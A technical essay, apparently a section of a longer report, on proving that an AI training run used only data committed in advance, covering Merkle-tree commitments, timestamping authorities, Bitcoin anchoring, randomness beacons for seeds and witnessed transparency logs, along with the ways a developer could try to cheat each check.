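The ban on sampling is essential because everything that Hatamizadeh and colleagues used could be kept on one isolated machine. Isolation also matters because it rules out hosted graders, search engines and people who supply labels during the run, all of which could respond to the learner's progress.

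To apply the test, a verifier could run the committed data loader twice, with different weights in place of the learner each time, and hash the text and labels of every batch. If the data is fixed, the two lists of hashes will be identical. The verifier would still have to read the code, since a loader could be written to detect a test and supply fixed data only then. Both the test and this way of applying it are inferences from the cases above, and no published trial of either seems to exist.

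Most developers also sample from the learner now and then to measure its progress. They can do this on a separate machine with saved checkpoints, as long as the results don't influence the run. A developer who changes the data mix in response to the scores is manually feeding the learner's results back into its training.

### The checklist

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest published list of what to fix in advance. In its setting, a customer hires an untrusted company to fine-tune a model. Before training, the customer publishes Merkle roots of the starting model and the dataset. It also publishes the optimizer, loss function, batch size, preprocessing, random seeds, data order, learning-rate schedule, numerical precision and stopping rule. Together these determine the batch and settings for every step.

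The customer writes the list in their design and has no reason to sabotage it, but in a dataset commitment the developer writes it, so a verifier has to check the list itself for loopholes. For example, a loss function that samples from the learner would pass as properly declared. The checklist below adapts their list to the narrower purpose of excluding fresh rollouts.

| What to commit | In what form | Feedback that could enter otherwise |
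|---|---|---|
| Input and target tokens | The exact token numbers that the trainer reads, after all preprocessing | A late preprocessing step inserts text from the learner |
| Loss weights, rewards and labels | One value per token or example | Somebody scores the examples after seeing what the learner does |
| Batch order | The full order, or a public rule and its seed | The loader picks examples that resemble the learner's current output |
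| Starting weights | A hash, or the generator and seed that produce them | The run starts from the end of an undeclared reinforcement learning run |
| Training code and settings | Source code, exact library versions, schedules and stopping rule | The code samples from the learner, or the developer adjusts settings in response to its behaviour |
| Any second model that supplies targets | A hash of its weights and a rule against updating them from the learner | The second model gradually turns into a copy of the learner |

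Tokens need particular care because the same text in a file can produce different tokens in a batch. For example, Hugging Face's library follows the user message "What color is the sky?" with a marker that opens the assistant's turn if the developer declares the file prompt-only, but with an end-of-text marker if the developer declares it complete text. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) proposes a safer design for audio, in which each leaf covers the sample's identifier, its label, a hash of the recording and a hash of the features computed from it. The training program recomputes the root before it loads any data and stops if the root doesn't match. For text, a developer could hash both the original document and its final tokens.

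The hash should cover the content of each document, not only its name. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) commits to a dataset with a Merkle root over a list of document IDs. This works if each ID is a hash of the document's content, but if the IDs are file names or serial numbers, the developer can replace a document without changing the root.

Weights and labels can carry a lot of feedback. Suppose a committed file contains 64 candidate answers to each of a million questions, and during the run the developer gives one answer to each question a weight of 1 and the rest a weight of 0. Each choice conveys up to six bits, so the developer can pass up to six million bits of feedback into the run without adding a token to the file.

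The order of the data can also influence training. Choi and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers steered a model's training just by rearranging genuine examples. More directly, a loader could use the order to approximate on-policy training. If the file held 10,000 recorded answers to one question, the loader could keep selecting whichever ones the learner was most likely to write at that point in training. The batches would then approximate the learner's fresh output, as far as the recorded answers allowed, without any program sampling from the learner. This is also an inference, and the approximation would probably be poor for long answers. Deriving the order from the dataset's hash prevents this kind of selection, and the comparison of two loader runs would expose it.

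The hash of the starting weights identifies the model from which the run began, but not how that model was produced. Without that information, a developer could finish a long reinforcement learning run, train for one more day on committed text, and present that last day as the model's entire training.

A code commitment must cover more than the main training script. A script that installs the newest version of a library at launch can behave differently from the one the verifier read. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* puts the data sources, filters, batch selection rule, optimizer settings and digests of the preprocessing code in one manifest. A notary can record the manifest's hash before training starts. Such a manifest should also cover the software image that contains the libraries.

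When a training run uses a second model, it is usually for distillation, where a student learns to match the probabilities that a teacher assigns to each possible next token. The developer could in principle record these probabilities in advance and hash them, but for 15 trillion tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, at two bytes per probability, they would take up three million terabytes. Committing to the teacher's weights and running the teacher during training is far easier. This is harmless if the teacher only scores committed text and its weights stay the same.

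A second model can drift during a run, as the comparison model of Hatamizadeh and colleagues does. After each step, the program replaces its weights with 99.9% of their old values plus 0.1% of the learner's. The original weights make up only 37% of the mixture after 1,000 steps and less than 1% after 5,000, so a hash taken before the run soon identifies a model quite different from the one in use. Such a model may still score committed text, as the learner may, but text it wrote would be close to a fresh rollout.

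### Building the tree

A developer can give each document its own leaf in the Merkle tree. A suitable leaf for document number i is

$$h_i=H(i\,\|\,r_i\,\|\,n_i\,\|\,x_i\,\|\,w_i),$$

where r_i is a salt, n_i is the number of tokens, x_i is the tokens themselves and w_i is the weights or labels. The position i ties the leaf to its place in the dataset, as in the design of Su and colleagues. The length n_i is there because "ab" followed by "c" gives the same string as "a" followed by "bc". Without it, a developer might be able to move the boundary between the tokens and the labels without changing the hash. The developer should also publish the total number of leaves, and use different prefixes for hashing documents and for joining hashes, so that nobody can pass off an internal node as a document.

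Several published designs omit the salt. The leaf formula in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* covers only the input, label and metadata, so someone with a leaf's hash can test guesses about its contents. A publisher that obtained the hash might find out this way whether the developer had trained on one of its books. The developer can compute each salt from the document's number and one secret key instead of storing 10 billion random 32-byte salts, which would take 320 GB. Revealing one document's salt then does not reveal the key or the other salts.

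To check the data without seeing all of it, the verifier picks leaves at random after the developer has published the root. For each leaf, the developer hands over the document, the salt and the hashes on the path to the root. If a fraction f of the leaves is defective, the chance that n random picks miss all of them is (1 − f)ⁿ. With 1% defective, 300 picks miss them all about 5% of the time, and the verifier needs about 30,000 picks for the same confidence if only 0.01% are defective.

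An opened leaf can show whether a record has a complete target and a recorded reward or is only a prompt, but not who wrote the text. Each opening also discloses some training data. Choi and colleagues suggest that a developer could give the verifier only hashes, and supply the matching data and weights on a secure cluster that both sides trust.

Leaves can instead cover whole batches, which suits a verifier who wants to re-run part of the training. With 16 million tokens per batch, a dataset of 15 trillion tokens has fewer than a million leaves, but opening one discloses 64 MB of text. To let a verifier open either a whole batch or a single document, a developer can make each batch leaf the root of a small tree of documents.

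### What it costs

The same 15 trillion tokens occupy 60 TB at four bytes each. Two bytes per token would be too few because they can distinguish only 65,536 different tokens. If one processor core hashes 1 GB per second, hashing the dataset takes about 17 core-hours.

That assumed speed is a reasonable round figure for SHA-256 on processors with built-in instructions for it, but processors without them may be several times slower. The command `openssl speed -evp sha256` measures the speed on a given machine. At a quarter of the assumed speed, the job would take 67 core-hours, which is still negligible compared with the compute needed to train on that much text.

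A single hash of the whole file has to run from beginning to end on one core. With a Merkle tree, many cores can hash different documents at once, so 64 cores would finish in about 16 minutes if the storage could deliver 64 GB per second. In practice, reading the data will probably take longer than hashing it.

Suppose the dataset has 10 billion documents, which makes the average document 1,500 tokens long. The tree needs 34 levels, since 2³³ is only about 8.6 billion. A proof that one document belongs to the dataset contains 34 hashes of 32 bytes each, or about 1.1 KB. For each opening, the developer sends the verifier the document and its proof, about 7 KB in total, so 30,000 openings come to roughly 210 MB.

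### Fingerprints that do not bind

Some tools produce a short code for a dataset for purposes other than committing to it. Trail of Bits' *Datasig* introduces a program that estimates how much two datasets overlap, which can help trace a poisoned dataset from one model to another. It uses a technique called MinHash, which in its basic form applies many hash functions to every item and keeps the smallest result from each function. The more items two datasets share, the more of these smallest values agree. With 400 values, the error is about 5%. In a test on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, the program estimated the similarity between the full training set and half of it at 52.5%, where the true figure was 50%.

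The same property makes the fingerprint useless as a commitment. If a developer replaced a million documents out of 10 billion with rollouts, there is about a 92% chance that all 400 values would stay the same. A developer who set out to cheat could keep the documents that supply the smallest values, at most 400 of them, and replace all the others, discarding any replacement that produces a smaller value. Two almost entirely different datasets would then have identical fingerprints. The fingerprint also ignores the order of the data. Trail of Bits doesn't offer the tool as a commitment, but a developer could publish a fingerprint next to a Merkle root to let outsiders estimate the overlap between datasets.

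### What open projects fix in advance

Several open projects already publish most of the items on the checklist, usually to make research reproducible. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, published the exact order of the training data for its Pythia language models, so anyone can reconstruct what a model read at each step. Choi and colleagues used this order to test their methods on the Pythia checkpoints. However, publishing the order doesn't show that it existed before the run. OLMo and LLM360, two other open projects, have released training data, code and intermediate checkpoints alongside their models. These releases also help later checks but have the same limitation.

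Marin, a project that started at Stanford, comes closer to committing in advance. *Stanford’s Marin foundation model* (Kilaru and Hall, 2025) describes an "open lab" that shares its code, data, hyperparameters and training logs. Marin records its experiments as public GitHub issues and documents them in real time. An issue can make a plan public before the run, but a plan in words leaves room for later decisions. While training its 32-billion-parameter model, Marin changed the batch size to 7,680 when it had three groups of chips to share the work, and later went back to 8,192. These were ordinary engineering decisions, but a strict commitment would have required a rule for them written beforehand.

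Marin has also announced an expected loss before a run, 2.252 for a model with 129 billion parameters (Liang, 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*). That commits the team to a forecast about the result, but a run on different data, or one that included undeclared training, could have reached the same loss.

None of these projects appears to have published a hash of its complete, ordered token sequence before training. Computing time can hardly be the reason, since each Pythia model was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which a single core could hash in 20 minutes at 1 GB per second.

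## Proving that the commitment came before the run

A hash does not show when it was computed. If EleutherAI hashed Pythia's training data today, it would get the same result as on the day the run began, so a verifier needs separate evidence that the data came first. That evidence has to show that the data existed by some time t₁ and that the run began no earlier than some later time t₂.

A timestamp on the dataset can show that the data existed by a certain date, but not that the run started later. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, point out that any amount of time may pass between a document's creation and its stamping, so a stamp is evidence only that nobody has backdated the document. Stamping the first checkpoint as well does not solve this problem. Suppose a developer stamps its dataset on 1 March and its first checkpoint on 3 March. The checkpoint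 could have existed since January, and the dataset could be full of its rollouts. To show that the run started after 1 March, the developer has to build into the run something that nobody knew before that date.

### Signatures from a timestamping authority

A timestamping authority is an organisation that signs a hash together with the current time. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), known as RFC 3161, sets out a standard procedure. The developer sends the dataset's hash, the name of the hash function and a nonce, a random number used once. The authority checks the hash's length but never sees the data. It adds the time and a serial number, signs everything and returns the result, called a token. The developer then checks the signature, the hash and the status of the authority's certificate. It also checks that the token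 contains the nonce it sent, which shows that the token is not a replay of an old reply.

A token gives the time to the second or finer, and it can include a margin of error. If the time is 12:00:00 and the margin is one second, the authority made the token between 11:59:59 and 12:00:01. Two such tokens normally establish an order only if their times are more than two seconds apart, but that is more than precise enough for a training run. The standard sets no price, but a token should cost very little compared with training, because the authority does little more than sign a short message.

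The verifier has to trust that the authority is honest, its clock is accurate and its key is secure. A corrupt authority can sign any date, and so can a thief who has its key. Buldas, Laud and colleagues note in *Time-Stamping with Binary Linking Schemes* that nobody can verify from such a stamp that the authority issued it at the stated time. Adams and colleagues warn that if a key leaks, nobody can trust any token signed with it, including the genuine ones. The authority's own records may then help to separate genuine tokens from backdated ones. Adams and colleagues also mention a more practical safeguard, which is to get tokens from two authorities, since a forger would have to corrupt both.

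A model may stay in use for many years, and if somebody breaks the hash function in that time, every timestamp token that relies on it comes into doubt. Haber and Stornetta propose timestamping the old certificate again with a newer method before the old method fails.

The token does not name the client, so the file the developer hashes should identify the developer and the run. A developer could still timestamp many datasets and later reveal only the convenient one, which is a reason to also publish commitments in a transparency log.

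### Linking each stamp to the one before

Haber and Stornetta wanted a service that would be unable to issue a false date even if it tried. Their solution puts part of each client's request into the next client's certificate. In reply to the n-th request, the service signs

$$C_n=(n,\;t_n,\;id_n,\;y_n,\;L_n),\qquad L_n=\big(t_{n-1},\;id_{n-1},\;y_{n-1},\;H(L_{n-1})\big).$$

Here t_n is the time, id_n identifies the client and y_n is the client's hash. The link L_n contains the previous request and a hash of the previous link, so every certificate depends on all earlier requests. The service then tells the client who made the next request. A verifier who doubts the developer's stamp can ask that next client for its certificate, which should contain the developer's hash. The verifier can repeat this check with as many later clients as it wants.

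To backdate a dataset from 5 March to 1 March, the service would have to insert the dataset's hash into certificates that other clients have held since 1 March. The only other way to cheat is to invent a chain of fake stamps so long that the verifier gives up checking it. Later versions of the scheme make this much harder by regularly publishing a hash. The service combines each round's requests in a tree and prints the resulting hash in a newspaper, so a forger would have to change every surviving copy. Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020) reports that the company Surety has used this method since 1995, and shows one of its hashes in the New York Times in 2018.

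A chain gives better evidence of order than of clock time. Just (1998) introduced this distinction between relative and absolute timestamps. Buldas and colleagues warn against assuming that the time in a certificate is correct. A verifier can establish the time independently by submitting its own random numbers at known times. If the developer's hash appears in the chain between the numbers that the verifier submitted at 09:00 and 10:00, the service received it during that hour. Without these numbers, the precision depends on how often other clients send requests, or on the length of a round, which was one second in Digital Notary.

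Checking a simple chain can be slow, because the verifier may have to go through every stamp between the two it is comparing. Buldas and colleagues added shortcuts that make the number of steps grow with the logarithm of the number of stamps. For a billion stamps, that means dozens of steps or perhaps a hundred.

Rival governments may not agree on any central service, but Haber and Stornetta offer a scheme that doesn't need one. A public generator uses the hash to pick the k participants who must sign it. If half of the participants are willing to lie, a cheat would have to try 2ᵏ hashes on average to find one that selects only liars. A developer could try hashes quickly by changing the dataset's salt, so k would have to be large, but 100 signatures should be enough.

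### Anchoring the hash in Bitcoin

Bitcoin's blockchain is a public chain of blocks, and computers around the world keep copies of it. Each block contains a batch of transactions and the hash of the previous block. Its header includes the time and a Merkle root of the transactions, so a hash inside a transaction must have existed before the block did. *OpenTimestamps* (Todd) describes a free service that timestamps data this way.

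The developer sends its hash to a server, which combines all the hashes that arrive within one second in a Merkle tree. The server passes the root to a second server, called a calendar, which later puts it into a Bitcoin transaction together with many others. The finished proof is a list of hashing steps that leads from the developer's file to a block header. The proof takes a few hours to complete, and until then the developer has to rely on the calendar to include the root. The servers cannot forge a proof, but they could lose one, for example if a calendar goes offline, so the developer should download the complete proof once it is ready.

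OpenTimestamps can be free because one transaction can cover any number of files. Todd used it to stamp the Internet Archive's 750 million files, according to Bitcoin Magazine's *OpenTimestamps Has Timestamped the Entire Internet Archive*. A dataset with a Merkle root needs only one stamp.

The time in a block header is probably accurate to within two or three hours, and almost certainly to within a day. A hash that arrives earlier can occasionally end up in a later block, so two proofs from the same afternoon do not reliably show which hash came first.

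Inserting a hash into a block from five days ago would mean redoing the computing work for that block and the roughly 720 blocks since. Miners, whose computers create the blocks, could more easily put false times on new blocks. Todd (2016), in *Interpreting nTime for the purpose of Bitcoin-attested timestamps*, proposes taking the latest time found in several consecutive blocks, starting with the one that contains the hash, and adding two hours to allow for honest errors. The result is too early only if dishonest miners created all of those blocks. Todd calculates that if they control half of the computing power, seven blocks give 99% confidence that the result is not too early.

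Tom Harding objected in a reply that dishonest miners could also work on a separate chain. He suggested calculating the chance that they complete the required number of blocks before the honest miners do. If dishonest miners have a fifth of the computing power and the verifier waits for six blocks, that chance is about 1.2%, whereas Todd's formula gives less than 0.01%. If they have half the power, the chance is 50% however many blocks the verifier waits for. Todd conceded that his figures assume miners who are unwilling to lose money on blocks the network rejects. He added that a verifier whose own Bitcoin software is up to date would not accept the separate chain unless it contained more work than the main one. For a dataset commitment, the simplest precaution is to leave at least a day between the stamp and the run.

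### Building a fresh random value into the run

Haber and Stornetta mention a case in which a stamp sets both an earliest and a latest time for a record. If a telephone exchange had to include data from the previous call in each new call's record, nobody could have made the new record before the previous call. Buldas and colleagues apply the same idea to signatures. The signer stamps a random number, includes that stamp in the document, signs the document and then stamps the signature, so the signing must have happened between the two stamps.

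A training run already has a suitable place for such a value, its random seed. The value can come from a randomness beacon, which publishes a new random number at regular intervals and keeps a dated record of the old ones. The developer first stamps its commitment, which must name the future beacon value that the run will use. When the beacon issues that value, b, the developer computes

$$s=H(s_D\,\|\,b),$$

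where s_D is the dataset-derived seed. The new seed s sets the starting weights and the data order. The verifier looks up b in the beacon's record, repeats the calculation and compares the starting weights.

Nobody could compute s before the beacon issued b, so the beacon's date is t₂. Applying this to training is an inference from the methods for documents and signatures, and no published training run appears to have used it.

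The developer must name the value in advance, because otherwise it could wait for several values and pick the one that gives the best starting weights, or use an old value. The verifier must also trust that nobody at the beacon gave the developer the value early. Some beacons reduce this risk by having several organisations compute each value jointly. A developer can also reduce it by combining values from two unrelated beacons. Keeping s_D in the formula protects against a leak, since the developer would still need the finished dataset to compute the seed.

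Bitcoin can serve as both timestamp and beacon. The developer could put its commitment in one block and take b from the hash of the block 144 places later, which usually appears after about a day. That hash depends on every earlier block, including the one with the commitment, so the order is certain even if all the clocks are wrong. A miner who colluded with the developer could discard blocks with unwelcome hashes, but would lose the reward for each one and gain only a slight influence over the seed.

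### Logs from the chips

Shavit's firmware proposal would give a different kind of evidence about timing. When a chip takes one of its random snapshots of the weights, it either stores the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to, or signs the hash and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts. In the server version, the chip stops until the server acknowledges the hash, so the server could record when each hash arrived. Shavit assumes in his calculations that each chip takes a snapshot about once every ten days. A run on 1,000 chips would produce about 100 snapshots a day, and the first hash would typically arrive within half an hour of the start.

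Unlike a beacon, these logs could support the claim that none of the monitored chips did any large-scale training in February. They are weaker evidence of when a particular run began, because the developer could have computed the same weights earlier on a chip without the firmware. They are also much harder to introduce than a beacon, which takes a few lines of code. Many chips already in use lack the necessary security features, and Shavit expects that a developer with unlimited physical access could defeat the protections, so inspectors would have to examine a sample of chips for damage.

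### A timeline with dates

Suppose a developer plans to train a model from random starting weights. At noon on 1 March it gets tokens for its commitment from two timestamping authorities and submits the hash to OpenTimestamps. The commitment names the first beacon value after noon on 2 March. The hash enters a Bitcoin block dated 15:00, and the latest time in the first seven blocks is 16:00. Adding Todd's two hours gives 18:00 on 1 March as the latest time the data could have been completed.

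At noon on 2 March, the beacon issues its value and the developer starts the run. At noon on 3 March, the developer stamps the hash of the first checkpoint. Even on the cautious Bitcoin estimate, the dataset was complete 18 hours before the run's weights could have existed. The checkpoint stamp also shows that the developer reached the checkpoint within 24 hours. If the chips it declared would have needed three days, something in its account is false.

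In both of the faulty timelines below, the developer hides a pre-recorded run. The seed depends only on the beacon value, so the proof that the commitment came before the run depends entirely on the dates.

| | Sound | Old beacon value | Backdated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date on the dataset's stamp | 1 March | 1 March | 1 March |
| Date when the developer finished the dataset | 1 March | 1 March | 5 March |
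| Date of the beacon value in the seed | 2 March | 24 February | 2 March |
| Date on the first checkpoint's stamp | 3 March | 3 March | 6 March |
| Time available to put the run's rollouts in the dataset | None | 24 February to 1 March | 2 March to 5 March |

The developer with the old beacon value could have trained before committing, even though its timestamps are genuine and in the right order. It could compute the starting weights on 24 February, train privately for five days and commit to the rollouts on 1 March. The verifier detects the old value by looking up its date, which is earlier than the commitment. If the developer claims to have used the value from 2 March, the starting weights that the verifier computes from that value won't match the developer's.

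The developer with the backdated token used the correct beacon value but trained privately until 5 March. It then hashed the recorded rollouts and persuaded a corrupt authority to date the token 1 March, so all the dates it presents are in the right order. An honest second authority would have dated its token 5 March. No Bitcoin block from 1 March commits to the developer's hash, and the hash that a linked timestamping service printed for that day would not incorporate it either. However, a verifier that accepts one token from one authority would not detect the backdating.

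### What the dates add to a dataset-derived seed

Including the dataset's hash in the seed would stop both of these developers without any clock, because adding the rollouts to the file would change the starting weights. For a model trained from random weights, a correctly implemented dataset-derived seed is therefore enough to show that the data came before the run. A beacon value still protects against implementation mistakes, such as training code that shortens the seed to 32 bits. A developer who must commit before the beacon issues its value cannot search for a seed that matches a private run, and each commitment has only about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of producing a match.

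Ruling out other models as the source of a dataset also requires dates. The seed shows that the learner did not write the examples, but another model from the same developer might have. If that model's seed includes a beacon value from 10 March, a dataset stamped 1 March cannot contain its rollouts. The model's release date would not be enough to show this, because the developer could have kept it private for months.

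In fine-tuning, the developer already has the starting weights, so a beacon value can only make the data order unpredictable. That stops a developer with a small dataset from searching for a seed that gives the order it wants. But before stamping the data, the developer can still fine-tune a model privately and add that model's rollouts to the dataset.

For fine-tuning, the useful comparison is between the stamp on the data and the earliest date the starting model could have existed. If the developer stamped the fine-tuning data on 1 March and pretraining used a beacon value from 2 March, no example can come from the pretrained model or any version fine-tuned from it. Most fine-tuning data will be newer than the starting model, and the gap between the dates is then the time the developer had to sample from that model. For example, a developer that downloads an outside model on its release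 date, 10 January, and stamps its fine-tuning data on 1 March has had 50 days to sample from the model.

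## Publishing commitments in a transparency log

A timestamp shows that a dataset existed by a certain date, but not how many other datasets the same developer stamped that day. This makes a many-commitments attack possible. Suppose a developer secretly stamps 500 datasets on 1 March, each with a different mix of text, and then trains a model with on-policy reinforcement learning. If the model is strong at mathematics, the developer reveals only the dataset with the most worked solutions, which has a genuine timestamp, and claims that the model learned from those solutions.

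The attack takes almost no effort, because one Merkle root can cover all 500 datasets and needs only one timestamp. A verifier who repeats part of the training would find that the revealed dataset does not produce the released weights, but not every verifier will have the checkpoints and chips to do this.

Extra commitments can also help a developer whose model really did come from the revealed dataset. The developer could train a model on each of the 500 and release the best one, a choice that conveys about nine bits of information. It could also exploit training code that shortens the seed to 32 bits. With a randomness beacon, a single commitment has only a tiny chance of matching a private run's seed, but 750 million commitments would raise the chance to 16%. One stamp could cover them all, and they could contain the same rollouts and differ only in s_rand.

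Scientists face a milder form of the problem when they preregister a study, which means publishing the plan before collecting any data. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) warns that AI experiments are so easy to re-run that researchers may be tempted to register a plan after seeing the results. In its template, researchers attest that they have not begun collecting data. This does not guarantee honesty, but it makes breaking the promise more damaging to a researcher's reputation.

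A transparency log lets everyone see how many commitments the developer has made. It defeats the attack only if the developer must open or account for every entry, since otherwise the 499 unused entries would have no consequences. The verifier must also treat a run without an earlier entry as a violation, or the developer could go back to private stamps. Both rules are inferences from the attack.

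### How a log works

The best-known transparency logs protect websites. A browser checks a site's certificate, a signed file in which a certificate authority vouches for the site's identity. If an authority makes a mistake or is hacked, an impostor may obtain a certificate for somebody else's site. Certificate Transparency puts certificates in public logs so that the site's real owner can discover the impostor's certificate. RFC 6962 defined the first version. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling describe its successor in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (RFC 9162) and note that the same mechanism could log any kind of binary data.

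Each log is a single Merkle tree that grows as the operator adds entries. When somebody submits an entry, the operator replies with a signed timestamp, which is only a promise to add the entry within a fixed period called the maximum merge delay. The operator also periodically signs a tree head, which contains the time, the number of entries and the Merkle root of the whole log.

A reader can then ask for two kinds of proof. An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the tree, in the same way that a developer can prove a document belongs to a dataset. A consistency proof shows that a later tree still contains everything in an earlier one, unchanged and in the same order. For a log with a million entries, a consistency proof has at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes.

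For example, suppose a verifier saves the root when the log has three entries and returns when it has seven. If h₁ to h₇ are the hashes of the entries, the two roots are

$$R_3=H(h_{12}\,\|\,h_3),\qquad R_7=H\big(H(h_{12}\,\|\,h_{34})\,\|\,h_{567}\big),$$

where h₅₆₇ combines the last three entries. The operator sends four hashes: h₃, h₄, h₁₂ and h₅₆₇. The verifier joins h₁₂ with h₃, hashes the result and compares it with the root it saved. It then computes h₃₄ from h₃ and h₄, combines that with h₁₂ and then with h₅₆₇, and compares the result with the new root.

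Suppose the operator has replaced the second entry, an unwelcome dataset commitment, with something else. That changes h₁₂. If the operator sends the old h₁₂, the comparison with the new root fails, and if it sends the new one, the comparison with the saved root fails.

An entry's timestamp is weak evidence of when it was added to the log. Laurie and colleagues do not require entries to be in strict chronological order, so a corrupt operator could add an entry today and date it last month. A verifier should look for the earliest tree head that includes the entry and that an independent party received when it was issued.

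Monitors are people or programs that download every new entry. A bank's monitor looks for certificates that the bank never requested. A monitor for datasets would count each developer's entries and list any that the developer had not opened or explained by a deadline.

### When the operator shows different logs to different readers

A consistency proof compares two tree heads that the same reader holds, so it cannot reveal that another reader was given a conflicting one. A corrupt operator could maintain 500 versions of the log, each with a different commitment from the same developer. If the verifier first looked at the log after the run, the operator could present the version whose commitment matched the finished model. That version would pass every check, so the many-commitments attack would work again.

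Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that an operator can evade auditing this way. They conclude that users have to trust each log's operator, and their specification doesn't cover remedies. An earlier draft, *TRANS (Public Notary Transparency)*, was more optimistic because readers can detect conflicting versions by comparing roots and consistency proofs. This works, but only if somebody organises the comparison.

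Independent witnesses can make this comparison routinely. Each witness stores the last tree head it signed. When the operator presents a new one, the witness requests a consistency proof between the two and signs the new tree head only if the proof is correct. An honest witness therefore never signs two conflicting versions of the log. A verifier accepts only tree heads with enough witness signatures.

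If there are n witnesses and a tree head needs k signatures, any two sets of signers share at least 2k − n members. With seven witnesses and five required signatures, the operator would need at least three dishonest witnesses to get two conflicting versions accepted, and the log would keep working with two witnesses offline. Rival developers and governments would be good witnesses, since they have little reason to collude. Witnesses handle only hashes, so they do not need to see any training data.

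Anchoring the tree heads in Bitcoin would not remove the need for witnesses. It would show that each version of the log existed by a certain date, but an operator can timestamp 500 versions as easily as a developer can timestamp 500 datasets.

### What existing logs record

Sigstore is a widely used system for signing software. As *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) explains, a publisher logs in with an existing account, receives a short-lived certificate and signs a file. Sigstore then records the signature in a transparency log called Rekor, where anyone can see who signed.

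The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has extended this kind of signing to AI models. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) describes the OpenSSF's model signing specification, which supports Sigstore but also ordinary keys and certificate chains. A model signed with an ordinary key need not appear in any public log. NVIDIA announced in July 2025 that it uses the specification to sign every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue. *Sentry* (2025) uses Sigstore's format to authenticate datasets as well as models.

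A signature on finished weights shows that nobody has changed them since the publisher signed, but it doesn't show what the publisher trained them on. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that publishers commonly sign only some files, such as the weights, and that signing a whole release is rare on open model hubs. The paper's attack uses templates and metadata that people can change after the signing. A dataset commitment that left out the template would have a similar gap, because a different template can change the tokens the learner receives.

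In June 2026, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, published a more general design called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust). In *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues compare the service that runs the log to a notary. An issuer signs a statement about an item, and the service checks that the statement meets its registration policy, adds it to the log and returns a receipt that anyone can verify offline. The issuer may encrypt the statement, and can attach a subject identifier so that readers can find all the statements about the same item. The document covers only software supply chains, for simplicity, but the design would also suit other fields.

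SCITT could hold dataset commitments, but nobody seems to have proposed a standard format for them. In late November 2026, IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page listed 39 related documents, most of them proposals from individuals. One is about fixing the criteria for an evaluation before it runs, and another is about releasing model weights. None of the titles mentions committing to training data before a run. The programming interface for SCITT services was still awaiting publication.

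*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), also an individual draft, comes closer. The developer signs a record containing a Merkle root of the training documents and the number of documents and tokens, then later signs a record of the weights that includes a hash of the data record. In Sharif's example, the data record is dated 15 March and the weights record 20 March, but he does not require the developer to sign the data record before training. He does not require a public log either, so a developer could sign many data records and link the weights to any of them.

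Other tools describe a model's components after the run. *AIBoMGen* (2026) presents a training platform that automatically produces a signed bill of materials, which lists what went into a trained model and the environment it was trained in. The CycloneDX format for such lists is now an official standard, ECMA-424. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* explains how to attach signed credentials to datasets and models so that users can detect tampering.

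None of these systems appears to require a record of the data before training. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) lists as a research direction committing to datasets in advance and publicly proving that every training step used only data consistent with the commitment. It cites earlier work in that area and warns that hashes depend on exact wording, which is a drawback for a publisher who wants to know whether a model trained on any version of an article.

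A developer could sign a dataset's Merkle root with Sigstore today, but no rule requires the developer to file one before every run and explain the entries it did not use.

### What a developer would file

Certificate Transparency offers a precedent for filing in advance. A certificate authority can submit a precertificate, announcing a certificate before issuing it. Laurie and colleagues treat the signature on a precertificate as a binding intent to issue. The authority is as responsible for an improper precertificate as for an improper certificate, even if it never issues the certificate. Anyone who sees the precertificate may presume that the certificate exists.

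A verifier could presume that every entry in a log of training runs represents a run, so a developer with 500 entries would have to account for 500 runs. By a deadline, the developer would link each entry to the hash of the resulting model, or declare that it had abandoned the run or never started it. For an unused entry, it would also have to open the dataset to the verifier. If 499 unused datasets were near-copies of the same rollouts, the verifier would know that the developer had committed many variants so that it could choose among them later.

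The company that controls the training should file the commitment, even if it rents the chips. The log's registration policy should require proof of the company's identity, because a developer that could file under ordinary login accounts might create hundreds of them. The policy should accept one key per company and count subsidiaries as part of the parent. Under SCITT, the issuer chooses the subject identifier, so a developer could give each alternative dataset a different subject. Monitors should group entries by company instead of by subject.

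Each company should also number its entries consecutively and put them all in one designated log. If it could use several logs, it might file an entry number 7 in each, all for different datasets.

The developer should file the commitment once the data is final, early enough that a witnessed tree head includes the entry before the beacon issues the value for the seed. If the maximum merge delay is 24 hours, a developer that files at noon on 1 March can expect a tree head by noon on 2 March and could name the value that the beacon will issue at noon on 3 March. Laurie and colleagues leave the length of the delay to each log.

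A developer could still hide a many-commitments attack in a single entry, because one Merkle root can cover 500 datasets as easily as one. The entry should therefore also state the number of documents. Each proof for a dataset of 10 billion documents contains 34 hashes, and combining 500 such datasets in one tree adds about nine more. If the developer declared 10 billion documents and later produced proofs of 43 hashes, the verifier would know that the root covered more than the declared dataset. The developer could instead declare all five trillion documents, but then the run would have to use all of them.

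| Item in the filing | Who sees it at first | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Company, entry number and deadline | Everyone | Monitors can count entries and notice gaps |
| Beacon value that the run will use | Everyone | Anyone can check that the entry came first |
| Salted hash of the remaining items | Everyone | The developer cannot change them later |
| Merkle root and numbers of documents and tokens | The verifier | One entry cannot stand for several datasets |
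| Hashes of the starting weights, code and settings | The verifier | The developer cannot switch to a different run |
| Estimated computing power | The verifier | The verifier can compare the plan with the actual run |

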